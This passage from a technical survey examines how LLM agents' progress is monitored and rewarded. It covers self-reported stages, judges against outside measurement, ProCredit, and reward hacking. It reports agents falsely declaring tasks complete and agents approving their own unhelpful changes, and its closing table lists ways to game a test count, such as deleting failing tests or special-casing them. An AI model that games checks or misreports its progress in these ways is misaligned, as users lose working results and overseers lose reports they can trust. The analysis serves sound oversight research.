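At the 25% setting, the monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 runs. About 23 of those would have failed and 16 would have succeeded, so without second attempts the success rate would have dropped from about 67% to 51%. Whether early stopping is worthwhile therefore depends largely on what happens after a run is stopped.

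### Returning to the last good state

In trials by Wang and colleagues, restarting from scratch brought the success rate back to 66.8%, almost exactly what the agent achieved without monitoring. Letting the agent inspect its old edits and use or ignore them in the new attempt raised the rate to 71.8% and used 44% more tokens than running each task once. When the researchers waited for five steps without an edit before interrupting the agent and taking its edits, the share of wrongly stopped runs that ended in failure fell from 18.8% to 8.8%.

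Another option is rollback, which saves a copy of the state at each new lowest count and restores the latest copy when the run goes wrong. If an agent reduces the failures from 40 to 12 and then breaks 60 tests, rollback recovers the 28 repairs. But at step 100 of the refactoring, rollback would restore a state with 40 failures and discard the new function that the agent needs.

The state with the lowest count is also not always the right one to return to. In the mistaken file search, the agent's history contained the wrong diagnosis in every state after step 6, and restoring the files would not remove it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) has a language model look for the latest point before the decision that doomed the attempt. It rolls back only when the whole attempt has become unproductive, since a single failed action may just mean that a preparatory step is missing.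 *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's history and its environment, but keeps a record of the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating it.

Shen and colleagues propose restarting when a fresh run with the remaining budget is clearly more likely to succeed than continuing. In their test, 240 fresh runs, started after 7 steps on average, succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But finding those restart points required resource-intensive measurements of q, so the result shows the potential benefit of better forecasts, not what an observer can achieve today.

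All of these methods work only if the operator can restore the earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that restoring internal data does not reverse a payment or a deletion in an outside system, and finds that very few systems can undo such effects. For these actions, the operator needs a check before the agent acts, because the count would rise only afterward, when the action can't be undone.

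## Readings by the agent, by a judge and by a measurement of the world

A reading of an agent's progress can come from the agent, from a judge, or from a measurement of the world. In the repository example, the agent might write that 12 tests still fail. A second language model, acting as the judge, might read the agent's log and edits and estimate that a third of the repairs are left. A program might run the protected copy of the tests and count the failures. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) call the judge an in-band evaluator because everything it reads comes from the agent. They call the measurement an out-of-band evaluator.

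| Source | What it can draw on | How the agent can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The instructions and the agent's own history | The agent writes the report |
| An in-band judge | The transcript, the files and the changes to them | The agent writes what the judge reads |
| An out-of-band measurement | Whatever the instrument records, such as sales or database entries | By changing the world, or by tampering with an instrument within its reach |

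### What agents report

Many harnesses let the agent decide when to stop. A September 2026 progress-bar study by Wang and colleagues examined 17 agent frameworks and found that in 13 of them the model's own output normally ends the run. That output may be an agreed phrase, a call to a "finish" tool, or a reply with no tool call. In one run of a telecom support task, the goal was a connection of at least 200 Mbps, but the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps when the agent declared the task done and the harness stopped.

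The main test used τ²-bench, in which an agent with tools helps a simulated customer. Each agent was told to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or complete. Before reading the agent's label, a program determined the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and checking the resulting state. The state doesn't show whether the agent has enough information to act, so the program accepted either of the first two labels until the agent took its first action.

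The table shows the share of correct labels for four generations of OpenAI models on the telecom tasks.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (formatting removed) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (formatting removed) | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were unreliable for most of the time when an observer would want a progress report. They also got worse as the work went on. In the first fifth of the partly-done stage, 21.7% of GPT-5.5's reports were right, compared with 7.3% in the last fifth. In the five models that did worst at this stage, 82–90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest marked the work as complete too early.

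GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error. It often described a finished task as unfinished, but never misreported a partly finished one. It reported completion at none of the 18 checkpoints that followed a transfer to a human, in tasks where the transfer was the right outcome. It also reported completion at none of 42 other checkpoints where the customer hadn't yet confirmed that the problem was solved. This may be a disagreement about what "complete" means, since a transferred customer still has a problem. A late report adds a few turns, whereas a false report of completion, like those recorded in PushBench, leaves work undone.

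### Missing, malformed and wrong reports

Astra originally scored zero at every stage because it wrapped all its replies in JSON, which the program that read the labels didn't accept. The figures in the table come from a second reading with the wrapper removed. Four other models attached a label to only 0.6–10.1% of their messages. Neither failure shows that a model had lost track of the task.

Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios, to separate these failures. In one, a user asks an assistant to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the assistant moves the meeting, and the model must write the next message, with a label showing that the task is partly done. The model can fail by leaving out the label, writing it in the wrong format, choosing the wrong one, or notifying the participants without reporting first. Every model receives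 the same history, so its own earlier mistakes cannot affect the result.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported less reliably before the task was finished than afterwards, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reported correctly on 97.9% of finished tasks and 2.9% of partly finished ones. GPT-5.5 showed no clear gap, because it was right only about half the time even at the end.

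Most failures in StageIF were missing reports or actions taken in place of reports. Wrong labels accounted for at most 13.6 percentage points at any stage, whereas on τ²-bench they made up nearly all the mid-task errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5. An operator can see that a report is missing and look for the information elsewhere, but a wrong report looks the same as a correct one.

### Asking in a different way

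None of the changes the researchers tried in StageIF generally removed the gap. Stating the true stage in the prompt closed at most a sixth of the gap in the six affected models. A reminder at the end of the prompt reduced missing reports from 25.4% to 16.6% at the two checkpoints where the agent could act, but about half the time the agents still acted instead of reporting. Letting four models reason before answering changed their scores by −12.5 to +7.5 points, compared with gaps of 52 to 88 points.

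When the original report was missing, a separate question about the current stage produced the correct answer in 98% of 2,654 requests, although the true stage was "gathering information" in every one. The researchers also asked 820 times about partly finished tasks that a model had reported as complete, and every answer repeated the error. Asking the same agent again is therefore not an independent check.

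An agent's reports can also change while the amount of remaining work stays the same. In another test, the researchers removed the tool needed for the next step and stated that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have reasonably understood "complete" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves, but their reports would still mislead an observer who wanted to know whether the user's task was finished.

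Relying on these reports can also end runs too soon. In a simulated environment, a harness that stopped whenever a label was missing completed 40.8% of tasks, while one that stopped when the model made no tool call completed 53.8%. Missing labels ended 22.7% of the first harness's runs, and false completions ended only 1.6%. The comparison isn't exact because only the first harness included the reporting instructions.

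A third harness used the environment's state, not the labels, to decide when to stop. It completed 81.1% of tasks when its prompts included an instruction to fill in missing details with default values, and 40.8% without that instruction. Reliable information about the stage did not help an agent that was waiting for an answer from the user.

### Training an agent to estimate its progress

An agent might give better readings if it learned from its own finished runs. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called RePro. The agent estimates its progress as a percentage at each step while it works. When the run ends, it learns whether it succeeded, reviews the whole run, and estimates its progress at each step again. Training rewards it for success, for increases in the retrospective estimates, and for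 live estimates that agree with the retrospective ones.

The researchers first asked the models to report their progress as a percentage. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this lowered DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the model treated an available colour as already selected and reported 80%. Showing the models earlier runs with retrospective progress estimates raised success to 59.6% and 47.3%. The same runs with random percentages gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so some of the gain came from the examples themselves.

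RePro produced larger gains in training, where average success on WebShop was 5.8 to 11.6 percentage points higher than with an otherwise similar method that asked only for live estimates. These gains show that the retrospective estimates are useful for training, but not that they are accurate. WebShop gives no independent score for each step, and Ma and colleagues say progress in such tasks has no objective ground truth.

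They therefore measured other properties of the estimates. Discrimination is the average gap between successful and failed runs at the same step:

D = average over steps t of (mean estimate at t in successful runs − mean estimate at t in failed runs).

Monotonicity is the share of steps at which the estimate does not go down. A run counts as flat if the estimate changes by less than one percentage point in at least half of its steps. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on WebShop.

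| Model and estimates | Discrimination (points) | Monotonicity, successful runs | Monotonicity, failed runs | Flat failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, baseline | 1.86 | 99.99% | 100.00% | 0.57% |
| 1.5B, RePro | 6.37 | 99.60% | 99.26% | 33.03% |
| 3B, baseline | 1.11 | 99.34% | 99.32% | 82.18% |
| 3B, RePro | 31.62 | 100.00% | 92.76% | 12.77% |
| 7B, baseline | −0.01 | 99.98% | 99.94% | 99.86% |
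| 7B, RePro | 19.34 | 99.99% | 95.72% | 6.45% |

High monotonicity means little by itself. The 7B baseline's monotonicity was close to 100% because its estimates hardly moved in nearly every run, and so rarely fell. With RePro, the estimates fell more often in failed runs than in successful ones, which is what an observer would want.

RePro's higher discrimination is harder to interpret because the baseline figures come from live estimates, while RePro's come from estimates made after the agent had learned the outcome. The prompt also tells the agent that a successful run should end near 100% and that the values should generally not fall. The method itself therefore produces some of the separation between successes and failures, and the comparison doesn't show how well an observer could tell them apart during a run.

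### Why the outcome does not settle each step

Suppose an estimator reads 80% throughout every run that succeeds and 20% throughout every run that fails. Its discrimination would be 60 points and its monotonicity 100%, each at least as good as RePro's best score. It would predict success very well, but it would not show progress within a run because its reading would never change.

A known outcome is also consistent with many different progress estimates for the steps before it. For a successful purchase in four steps, estimates of 0, 10, 20 and 100% fit the result as well as 0, 60, 90 and 100%. A failed purchase doesn't determine the earlier estimates either. A shopper might find the right shirt in the right size and then order a different one by mistake. The earlier steps had brought the purchase closer, so an estimator that lowers its estimates for all of them because of the final error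 records progress less accurately.

The estimate also depends on what the agent believes about the world. In one RePro run, the agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for the dress shirt the user wanted and reported 100%. It lowered the estimate to 0% after choosing the wrong colour, then returned to 100% and bought the wrong shirt. Retrospective estimates would not have helped an observer prevent this purchase, because they are made only after the run ends.

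### An agent that improves a website

Park and Choi, two independent researchers, became interested in outside measurement after observing an agent that ran a consumer web service for about six weeks. The agent judged its own work cycles, accepting any that produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and search listings were zero or flat. The agent noticed this, but its description of the problem counted as another new way of analysing it.

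The rules then changed so that a separate program checked outside signals, and the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This was a single deployment with no comparison group. Park and Choi treat it only as the motivation for an experiment, which they published in July 2026.

In the experiment, an agent edits a website to get more people to sign up. It can change the landing page, the signup steps and the advertising text. The visitors are simulated, and a program calculates the probability of a signup using a fixed formula based on four features of the site: whether it has a clear signup button, the page size, the number of signup steps and the text length. The same visitors return after every change, so chance cannot make an improvement look like a loss.

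The agent and the simulator ran on separate networks. Before each run, a test confirmed that the agent could not read a secret string held by the simulator. The researchers checked for the string after every cycle and never found it. The agent could affect the signup count only by changing the site.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes stayed on the site and rejected ones were rolled back. The three evaluators were:

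- Self-report, which accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and given a reason.
- A judge, which was a stronger model than the agent. It read the whole site, the agent's summary, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions could make the page too heavy.
- An outside measurement, which accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

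Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles. The agent claimed that its change was an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 30 of the changes (56%) did not increase signups. The table's counts of accepted changes are derived from the reported rates.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest average signups | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
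| Judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside measurement | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All the sites started with about 33 signups on average, and all improved, because the agent soon found changes that helped a lot, such as removing signup steps. In one run with self-report, signups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. The agent then added customer testimonials and other plausible features, which reduced signups to 91, but it recorded six improvements in a row.

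The judge was stricter, but 4 of the 9 changes it accepted (44%) reduced signups. It accepted a redesigned page header that reduced signups by 23 and rejected changes that would have added 15 and 16. The last row is perfect partly by construction, because an evaluator that accepts only measured gains cannot accept a loss, and its site cannot get worse by the same measure.

### When the judge can see what counts

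The researchers also gave the agents a task in which the judge could check success from the files. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. This time the same judge accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected every change that didn't. Self-report still failed, since half of the changes accepted on the basis of it brought no progress.

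In an earlier version of this test, 17% of the changes the judge accepted were unhelpful, partly because the researchers had cut off some of the judge's input and had not shown it the exact changes. Fixing both problems brought the share down to zero.

The outside measurement may also have had an unfair advantage, because its feedback included the number of signups, and the agent could have learned from this which changes worked. The researchers repeated the test with the numbers hidden, so the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted its change. The average final result was 110 signups, almost the same as the 113 with full feedback. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from keeping good changes and removing bad ones, although three runs are too few to rule out a smaller effect from the signup numbers.

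### Would a better judge be enough?

Park and Choi argue that a judge's quality matters less than what it can see. They tested whether a strong judge could match the outside measurement to within 5 percentage points of error, and the difference was 44 points. Their view is supported by the second task, where the same model succeeded as the judge and the only change was how visible success was.

The files did contain some information about the outcome, however. The judge could work out the page size, text length and number of steps, which are inputs to the simulator's formula, but it lacked the formula's weights. With them, it could have predicted the signups exactly without observing any visitors. The judge therefore needed information about how changes to the site affect signups, and measuring the outcome is only one way to get it.

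On a real website nobody knows the formula, but a judge might learn to make useful predictions from thousands of earlier changes and their results. This experiment could not show whether that is possible, because the researchers chose the formula's weights themselves and the judge never learned how its earlier decisions had turned out. The researchers note that, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts consider promising fail to improve results in real online experiments. This suggests that prediction is hard, though a better judge could still be useful.

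The sample is also too small to establish how good this judge was. The judge accepted 5 of 8 improvements and 4 of 10 unhelpful changes, which could reflect weak skill or luck. The paper's claim that the judge's decisions were effectively independent of the results is therefore too strong. The experiment included only one judge, so it cannot show whether errors fall as judges get better.

A judge may be unreliable even when it can see the success criteria. Park and Choi, like Wang and colleagues, cite a 2026 study by Laksh Advani of agents that falsely claimed success on tasks with checkable answers. No combination of five judges and five prompts detected these claims reliably, and giving the judges the success criteria did not help. Checking five requirements on a small website is much easier than following a long run.

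The experiment is a pilot with one agent model and a very simple simulated world. The researchers also changed their main definition. They had planned to count only accepted cycles that left signups exactly the same, but every unhelpful change that the self-report and judge evaluators accepted reduced signups, so all three evaluators would have scored zero. Counting losses as well is sensible, and the researchers disclose the change, but the result is exploratory.

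### The cost of measuring the world

An outside measurement can be accurate and still miss part of the goal. In one cycle, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. Signups rose by 7, which counted as an improvement, but the judge had rejected the change because it would bring in unverified accounts. The table lists that rejection as one of the judge's errors, though many website owners would agree with the judge.

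Real measurements are also slower and noisier than the simulator's. Suppose 5% of a site's visitors sign up and a change raises this to 5.5%. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 30,000 visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A site with 1,000 visitors a day would need two months to test one change, while an agent could propose dozens in an afternoon. To evaluate most of these changes, the operator would have to rely on a judge or on a faster but less direct measurement.

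Like rolling back to the lowest failure count, a rule that accepts only immediate gains would discard a refactoring before its benefits appear. Park and Choi suggest applying the rule only after results have been flat for some time, so the operator again has to choose how long to wait.

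## What happens when an agent is rewarded for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

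The distance to the goal was a good quantity to monitor, since anyone who plotted it would have seen that the rider was getting no closer. Using it as a reward caused the problem because, unlike monitoring, training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever brought it reward.

Researchers still want to reward progress because success on long tasks is rare. Many training methods have a model attempt the same task several times and train it on the differences in reward between attempts. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, calculate that if a model solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time. If the only reward is pass or fail, the model learns nothing from such a group because every attempt gets the same reward.

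### Paying for changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to reward progress without making circles profitable. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which should be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a reward that arrives n steps later counts γⁿ times as much. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter and F is the change in potential.

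Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give a small example. A cyclist loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the trainer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. The cyclist then gains 2 points for a move forward and loses 1 for a move back. Each round trip earns 1 point, so the cyclist can do better by riding back and forth forever than by finishing. Suppose the trainer instead rewards changes in a potential that rises by 3 with each place along the road. A move back then loses 4 points, and a round trip loses 2, as it did before the trainer added anything.

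The cancellation works for routes of any shape. Over a run from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did. The extra rewards therefore change the total by the same amount for every policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. The best policies without the extra rewards are still the best with them, and no new ones join them. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in general, although some may be safe in particular environments.

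The theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the state, and that the state includes everything that affects what can happen next. With γ = 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state, where the potential is zero. The theorem covers which policies are best, but not whether training will find one or how long that will take.

A good potential can shorten training considerably. In one of the original experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the researchers based the potential on how many flags were left. The ideal potential is the true value of each state. In a task where the agent loses one point per step, that value is the negative of the expected number of steps left.

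### Repairing and breaking the same test

Suppose the agent in the repository example earns one point whenever the count of failing tests falls by one. The table compares three runs of up to 300 steps. The refactoring is the one described earlier, in which the count rises from 40 to 90 before it falls to zero.

| Run | Points if only gains count | Points if losses count too |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs all 40 tests | 40 | 40 |
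| Refactors, then repairs the rest | 90 | 40 |
| Repairs and breaks one test 150 times | 150 | 0 |

If only gains count, the third agent earns the most reward without making net progress, and with more steps it could earn any amount. Subtracting losses cancels those gains. Refactoring is not penalized overall, since the agent loses 50 points when it installs the new function and earns them back later. Rewarding only increases in a running maximum, such as the progress rate in *AgentBoard*, would also remove the reward for looping, but the agent could then do damage later without losing reward.

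The discount in the formula matters too. Suppose that γ is 0.95, the potential starts at zero, and the reward is the plain change in potential. Repairing a test adds 1 point now, and breaking it on the next step subtracts only 0.95 after discounting, so the agent gains 0.05. Under the formula, the repair adds 0.95 and the later loss of 1 point is discounted to 0.95, so the two cancel.

Rewarding the level of progress at every step, instead of the change, creates a different problem. An agent that had repaired 39 of 40 tests would receive nearly the full reward again for each step it delayed finishing. Hu and colleagues tried this kind of reward on a 9-billion-parameter model. Runs became longer, and more of them filled the model's context before the agent submitted its work. The model trained on levels solved 6% of test tasks at least once in five attempts, while the one trained on changes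 solved 11%, a gap of probably one task. The level-based version also gave turns no credit for later progress, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding levels.

### How ProCredit assigns credit

ProCredit, which Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the idea to language-model agents. It builds on GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of attempts at one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. ProCredit works as follows:

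1. After each turn, a program reruns the task's acceptance checks and records the fraction that pass, Φₜ.
2. The turn earns a progress reward, rₜ = 0.5 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁).
3. The attempt's score is the sum of its progress rewards plus an outcome reward R, which is 1 if the attempt passes every acceptance check and 0 otherwise. The trainer compares this score with the rest of the group by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
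4. Each turn also has a return, which is R plus all the progress rewards from that turn onwards. The trainer subtracts the average return over all turns in the group.
5. The turn's credit is the sum of the results of steps 3 and 4.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the alarm task. One attempt only reads the list of alarms and scores 0, a second leaves the "Work" alarm on and scores 0.333, and a third passes all three checks and scores 1.5. The table shows the second attempt.

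| Turn | Checks passed | Progress reward | Return | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the alarm list | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.333 | −0.686 |
| Moves the wake-up alarm | 1 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.333 | −0.686 |
| Switches off "Gym" | 2 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.853 |
| Declares completion | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.019 |

Every turn of this attempt has negative credit because the attempt did worse than the group's average. Training discourages the false declaration most. It discourages the useful turns less than the turns of the attempt that changed nothing, which each have a credit of −1.443. From one turn to the next, credit falls by exactly the progress reward that the earlier turn earned.

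### Results on AppWorld

The main test was AppWorld, a simulated environment where agents complete tasks across several applications. Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 90 tasks, with three training runs for each method. They tested the models on 168 ordinary tasks and on 417 harder ones that include applications absent from training. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

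| Method | Ordinary, 4B | Ordinary, 9B | Ordinary, 35B | Harder, 4B | Harder, 9B | Harder, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.8 | 19.5 | 37.3 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 27.8 |
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| Best method with outcome rewards only | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| GRPO plus final progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

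ProCredit has the highest average in every column, but its lead over the next best method is always smaller than that method's standard deviation across its three training runs. The lead is about 4 points for the smallest model and only 0.2 points for the largest on ordinary tasks. Larger models fail less often, so rewarding partial progress helps them less. ProCredit also beat GRPO by 2 to 4 points at each size in ToolSandbox, a second environment with only 21 test tasks.

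The method in the fourth row gives each attempt the same total score as ProCredit but spreads the credit evenly over its turns. It did no better than plain GRPO in two of the six columns and only slightly better in the others. So scoring failed attempts by how far they got did not help much on its own. Most of the benefit came from crediting progress to the turn where it happened. Spreading a turn's reward along its tokens lowered the 4B model's result to 63.2%, below GRPO, but made almost no difference for the largest model.

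Discounting had the largest effect of any single change. When Ma and colleagues lowered the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.95 in the turn-level returns, ProCredit's results on ordinary tasks fell to 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1%. With each additional turn, even a necessary one, later rewards counted 5% less toward the credit of earlier turns. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90% of the time. The 9B model learned to use fewer turns. On the hardest tasks, it went from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

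Potential-based shaping cannot prevent this, because it preserves the best policy for the discounted task, and discounting the outcome reward already favours short runs. Favouring short runs is sometimes useful. For example, *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount that depends on length to shorten models' written reasoning, and reports better results with fewer tokens. But an agent that needs 30 turns to complete a task has less it can cut.

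### Credit for unfinished work

ProCredit departs from the original theorem only by letting the agent keep its progress rewards at the end of an attempt. The theorem requires a potential of zero at the end, which would take back all those rewards on the last turn and give every failed attempt at a task the same score again. Ma and colleagues prove that a successful attempt still scores at least 1 point more than any failed one. They also prove that the best policies stay the same if some policy can complete the task every time.

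If no policy can always finish the task, rewarding progress may favour an agent that succeeds less often. Suppose one agent never finishes but always passes 80% of the checks, and another finishes one time in ten and otherwise passes none. With ProCredit's weight, their average scores are 0.4 and 0.15, so training would favour the agent that never finishes. Hu and colleagues also keep the final potential, at half of ProCredit's weight, and acknowledge that this changes the objective. With their weight, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.125, so training would still favour the agent that never finishes.

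Making progress rewards very small may not prevent training from collapsing. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded agents for improvements in how well they predicted their next observation. These rewards could total at most 0.1 over a whole run, while success was worth 10. All eleven runs that kept both this reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. On household tasks in a text-only world, the agents settled into situations where nothing surprising happened, so their predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to about zero.

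When every attempt in a group fails, only the small rewards differ, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies those differences. Scores of 0 and 0.01 have the same effect as scores of 0 and 1. Wang tried three weights over a tenfold range, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division returned the success rate to that of agents without the prediction reward.

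Wang's potential was a score for the model's own predictions, so the theorem did not apply to it. ProCredit reads its potential from the environment, and an agent can raise it only by changing the state. But ProCredit uses the same division when it compares attempts, so in a group where every attempt fails, a weight of 0.05 would produce the same comparison as 0.5. Only the progress checks determine which failed attempt ranks higher, so their flaws matter even when their weight is small.

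### Queries and unseen damage

Reading the alarm list passes no check and gets no progress reward, although the agent needs the information. The query still gets credit indirectly, because its return includes the rewards for later progress. In the table, it has the same credit as the turn that moves the wake-up alarm. A pointless query in the same place would have received the same credit. The model can learn to distinguish useful queries from pointless ones only over many attempts, if attempts with useful queries tend to get further.

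*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a method that rewards exploration in groups where every attempt fails. The reward is based on the share of steps that show the agent something new, so repeating a query earns nothing. But new information may be irrelevant. When the researchers resumed failed attempts from where they had ended, those in which the agent had seen more did only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

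The second, more serious weakness is that ProCredit's measure includes only the checks that fail at the start, so that progress begins at zero. In the repository, it would include the 40 failing tests and leave out the 160 that already pass. A careful agent that repairs 20 tests and breaks nothing would score 0.25, while a careless one that repairs all 40 but breaks 30 of the others would score 0.5.

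The outcome reward catches this damage because it requires all 200 tests to pass. The careless agent gets no outcome reward and scores well below the 1.5 points of a successful attempt. But the careful agent's outcome reward is also zero, so in a group with no successes, the careless agent ranks above the careful one. The outcome reward also doesn't show when the damage happened. The turn that broke 30 tests gets a progress reward of zero, the same as a turn that only read a file.

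Counting all 200 tests would correct the ranking, because the careful agent would raise the fraction passed from 0.80 to 0.90 and the careless one only to 0.85. Hu and colleagues go further by generating tasks from a hidden, fully correct solution. Their potential reaches 1 only if the final verifier would accept the work, and it falls when the agent destroys something it had completed. Most real tasks don't come with such a solution, and neither the progress reward nor the outcome reward would penalize damage that the acceptance checks don't cover.

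### A direct route to the wrong goal

Potential-based shaping stops an agent from gaining reward by repeating a loop, but the agent can still pursue the wrong goal. An agent that deletes 40 failing tests lowers the number of failing tests from 40 to 0 without ever raising it, so it earns 40 points whether or not increases are penalized. If the outcome reward depends only on whether any test still fails, the agent earns that too. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because deleting tests was already as good as repairing them under the original reward.

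*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping reward gives the model something else to exploit. Here the progress reward could also make it easier for the agent to learn the existing shortcut of deleting tests. With only an outcome reward, training would not reinforce deletion until the agent had deleted all 40 tests in one attempt, whereas a progress reward would reinforce the first deletion.

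## How a measure can fall while the work is not done

An agent that deletes failing tests exploits the difference between a true goal and a proxy, a quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. In the repository example, the proxy is the number of failing tests, and the true goal is a program that works for its users. Training on a proxy makes the problem worse, but the problem can also arise without training. An agent may have instructions to bring the count to zero, or a harness may run several agents and keep whichever program fails the fewest tests.

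### Proxies that never prefer the worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. Let J(π) be the average score that a policy π earns, with higher scores better. A proxy and a true goal are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if no switch from one policy, π, to another, π′, improves the proxy while making the real result worse. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score when one is better.

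For example, let π be an agent that repairs 30 faults so that 30 of the 40 failing tests pass, and let π′ be the agent that deletes all 40 tests. The failing count falls by 30 under π and by 40 under π′, so π′ scores better on the proxy even though it repairs no faults. This one pair is enough to make the count hackable.

A proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic gives a higher score to a robot that cleans just the attic than to one that cleans the other two rooms. In this example, omissions are safe only if the rooms left out matter no more in total than any single room the proxy counts.

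The condition is much harder to meet when agents can act at random, as language models usually do. Suppose 4 of the 40 failing tests check whether the program loses data, and the user cares mostly about those.

| Agent | Failing tests repaired | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs the 36 minor faults | 36 | 20 |
| Repairs everything | 40 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin between nothing and everything | 20 on average | 50 on average |

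Both measures put the agents in the same order until the coin toss is included. The proxy then gives a higher score to the agent that repairs the minor faults than to the coin toss, although the user would do better with the coin toss. Two measures rank every such mixture the same way only if they match on how much better each result is, as well as on which is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may randomise freely, an unhackable proxy must either be constant, and so useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true goal does. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but few agents are restricted to such a list.

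Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies the proxy scores wrongly are ones that no agent is likely to find, and a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that compares the agent with an ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. A proxy that correlates with the true goal under the base policy is hackable if optimising it gives a worse real result than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. A count of failing tests can still be hackable under it, since deleting every failing test brings the count to zero but leaves a worse program than ordinary repair work would.

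### Five ways to bring the number down

The table shows how five kinds of gaming would look in the repository. Each breaks at least one of the four conditions for reading a falling count as progress.

| What the agent does | Failing tests at start and end | Original faults repaired | Main condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the failing tests | 40 → 0 | 0 | The reading is outside the agent's power |
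| Makes the program recognise the tests and return the expected answers | 40 → 0 | 0 | Zero means that the goal is met |
| Repairs 35 easy faults and avoids the 5 that lose data | 40 → 5 | 35 | The count reaches zero within the budget |
| Adds 160 trivial failing tests, then makes them pass | 200 → 40 | 0 | A fall means that less work remains |
| Finishes all repairs by step 60, then installs one every six steps | 40 → 0 | 40 | A fall means that less work remains |

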